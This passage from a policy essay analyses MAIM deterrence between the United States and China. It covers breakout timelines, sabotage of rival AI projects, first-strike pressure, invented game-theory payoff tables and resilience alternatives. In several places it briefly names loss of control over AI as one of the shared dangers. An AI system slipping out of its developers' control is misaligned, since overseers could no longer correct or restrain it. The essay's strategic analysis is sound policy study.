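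Hendrycks and Khoja describe a gradual route in which states start with loosely defined red lines and the spying and sabotage they can already do, and clarify the red lines through talks. Deterrence can then lead to verification, because each side would rather see into the other's project than race blindly. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states would accept inspections without the pressure of deterrence, or that wary rivals would accept a halt that nobody could enforce.

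This answers the charge if the first threat works at least some of the time without inspections. In the worked example, sabotage stops a 26-week breakout 65 per cent of the time, which gives the deterring state some leverage. It has none against a six-week breakout, because the chance of stopping one is zero. Threats can therefore help to win transparency while breakouts are still long, but a deterring state that waits until they are short will have to offer something else.

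Diplomacy may also produce some transparency without a threat. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. AI was on the agenda again when Xi visited the White House in September. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) discusses how the two governments might do so. A channel for talks would provide much less transparency than inspectors in data centres, but it could at least help a government ask about a suspicious sign before acting on it.

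Transparency that lets a rival look into a project may also help the rival damage it. Barnett and Scher write that mutual threats of sabotage require security strong enough to keep AI from criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let states watch and sabotage one another. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should not pursue the highest of five recognised security levels, which is meant to withstand the most capable state hackers. It is hard to see how a company could let in one foreign intelligence service while keeping everyone else out.

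### Faster decisions and ready options

The deterring state can plan much of its response in advance without an agreement. Delaney recommends contingency plans so that leaders have better options if they suddenly decide to halt a rival's AI.

In the worked example, deciding takes four weeks and preparation takes six, and the two overlap. Halving the decision delay alone saves nothing, because preparation still takes six weeks. Cutting preparation alone to one week saves only two weeks, because the services would then have to wait for the leaders' decision. Doing both saves four weeks. If better sources also halve the detection lag, the response time falls from 15 weeks to seven, still one week too long for a six-week dash. Halving the leading state's chips as well would give a margin of one and a half to nine weeks.

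Staying ready to carry out sabotage is a continuing expense. It can also alarm the rival, because a network's owner can't easily tell an intruder who has only prepared to sabotage it from one who is about to.

An agreed trigger saves time, but the leading state can work around it. In the Perry World House collection, Mueller warns that a rival can safely approach a precise red line, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept it further away. He adds that leaders dislike rigid commitments, and that in the past decade American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats. A government could keep some of the time saved and some of the benefit of vagueness by writing a precise trigger into its own plans and describing it only loosely in public.

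Where data centres are built can also affect how soon leaders act. Delaney suggests building them far from cities and important military sites, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. If this cut the risk of war from 30 to 10 per cent, and sabotage had an even chance of success, leaders could act when they were 20 per cent sure of a dash instead of 60. With evidence arriving at 0.5 nats a week, they would reach that point about three and a half weeks sooner. But the leading state would have to choose the remote site, and it may prefer one near civilians, since Mueller notes that placing likely targets there can make a state's threats of retaliation more believable.

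Removing people from the decision would save the most time. Mueller mentions the extreme case, an automatic response like the doomsday machine that the strategist Herman Kahn imagined. No one could stop such a system from acting on a mistake. In September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled that five American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

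### Pressure to strike early

Faster responses can make each side afraid of being too late. Suppose a state loses 2 units if it strikes first, 10 if its rival does, and nothing if neither strikes. It should wait if it thinks the chance of a rival strike is below 20 per cent. An ambiguous warning that raises its estimate from 10 to 25 per cent is enough to make it attack. The rival may notice its preparations and reason the same way.

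Mazarr fears that MAIM would lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other so intensely that misperception becomes likely. He thinks no intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that clear escalation ladders and regular talks would make early strikes less likely than in a race without them. They may be right when breakouts are long. But a six-week breakout leaves little time for talks, and a ladder that adds six weeks would take as long as the breakout itself.

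The pressure can exist even when neither side has misread the evidence. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's classic explanation of why rational states fight even when a deal would leave both better off. States may hide how strong or determined they are, and they may be unable to commit to a deal. Delaney thinks the commitment problem is especially serious before one state reaches superintelligence.

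Suppose the deterring state could expect to get half of what is in dispute by fighting now, but only a tenth if it waited until after the leading state's dash. It gains by fighting now if its losses from the war would be less than the difference, four-tenths of what is in dispute. The leading state might promise it a third to keep the peace. But nothing would make the leading state keep that promise once it was dominant, so the deterring state may fight anyway.

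The leading state will also react to a faster response. It may keep its breakout more secret, which lengthens the detection lag again, or it may rush to finish sooner. If a breakout takes 16 weeks and the response takes 15, sabotage takes effect a week before the breakout is complete. By skipping two weeks of safety tests, the leading state can finish a week before the sabotage takes effect. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the Perry World House collection that competition already pushes companies to cut corners on safety.

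Slowing AI down has its own risk if Kreps is right that the long, uncertain period before AGI is the dangerous one. She concludes that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Openness would help whether AI development is fast or slow, but a faster race would give a deterring state less time to correct a mistake or respond to a real breakout attempt.

### What the game models find

Root models the race to AGI as a series of games between the United States and China, starting with a game played once in which each country chooses whether to sabotage the other. The payoffs below are invented but have the same structure as Root's. The first number in each cell is the United States' payoff.

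| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| United States sabotages | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States and China each gain a point by sabotaging, whatever the other does. They end up with 2 points each when they could have had 4 each.

Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that come with an AGI breakthrough. Each makes the rivalry less stable. This is surprising for repeated play, because rivals who meet again can usually punish a betrayal. With the payoffs above, cooperation can last if both sides see at least a one-in-three chance of another round and would respond to one betrayal by sabotaging in every later round. A decisive weapon could undermine this, because a state that betrays its rival and wins need not fear retaliation in the next round.

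In the final version, Root includes dangers that build up over time for both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. These could create conditions for cooperation. In the invented game, suppose each country loses 2 points to such dangers unless both cooperate. Sabotaging a cooperative rival then earns 3 points instead of 5, which is less than the 4 points for cooperating. But if the rival sabotages, sabotaging back earns 0 and cooperating earns −1, so each country will cooperate only if it expects the other to.

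Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the invented game, restraint is rational once the shared dangers are large enough and each side trusts the other to hold back. Inspections can provide some of that trust. Delaney points out that without inspections, each side is under pressure to defect first. None of these games shows how likely sabotage is, because the results depend on payoffs that nobody can measure.

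### Strategies that don't need sabotage to be on time

Several RAND researchers would rather make states safe enough to live with a rival's progress. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it, and it draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

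Mazarr makes a similar proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so it doesn't fall far behind, and protect its society against AI-enabled attacks. It would hide, disperse and defend parts of its AI infrastructure. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace then rested on each side's ability to retaliate after any attack, which left neither with a reason to strike first.

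Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack on AI projects into three approaches:

- *Protect and preempt:* A state hardens, hides or duplicates its facilities, or disables the attacker's weapons first. It pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever it has left unprotected.
- *Threaten and respond:* A state promises retaliation. This may be cheaper for a country that already has strong armed forces, but small or anonymous attacks are hard to deter.
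- *Reassure and reward:* A state makes peace more attractive, for example through joint development or exchanges of technology. Such rewards work best when they continue only as long as the rival behaves well.

Mueller warns that the approaches can conflict, because a state can't maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals. The table applies this point to MAIM. The leading state takes each measure unless the table lists a different state.

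| Measure | Effect on the timing condition | Fits with MAIM? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding and dispersing data centres | Longer detection and preparation, smaller setback | No |
| Hardening and active defence | Longer preparation, smaller setback | No |
| Threatening retaliation | Longer decision | No |
| A mutual promise not to attack | Longer decision, and little preparation if both keep it | No |
| Better intelligence, in the deterring state | Shorter detection | Yes |
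| Counters to AI-enabled weapons, in the deterring state | Longer breakout, smaller prize | Yes |
| Shared benefits from AI | Less to gain from a dash | Yes |

The conflicts can be large. If hiding and hardening double the detection lag and the preparation time in the worked example, the response grows from 15 weeks to 29. In a 26-week dash, sabotage would then come three weeks after the end instead of 11 weeks before it. Mueller considers the ability to trace attacks plainly desirable, but it would also make a deterring state hesitate, because that state could no longer hope to stay anonymous.

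Resilience can still reduce the pressure to strike early. In the example of mutual fear, a state that would lose 4 units instead of 10 if struck first can wait until it thinks an attack is 50 per cent likely. A state can also start protecting itself before it detects a dash, which is an advantage when breakouts are short.

These strategies depend more on how large a rival's advantage becomes. If that advantage arrives as slowly as Mazarr expects, states will have time to build counters. If AI produced a decisive weapon within weeks, a deterring state might be unable to stop it even with well-protected data centres. Protecting data centres also doesn't stop a rival from losing control of its AI, one of the dangers MAIM is meant to prevent.

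The change from one strategy to the other could be dangerous too. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Suppose the leading state starts moving its chips into protected sites and needs two years to finish. The deterring state then has a reason to attack while the chips are still exposed, because sabotage will soon stop working. It would find a promise not to attack hardest to keep during those two years, when the promise would be most useful.
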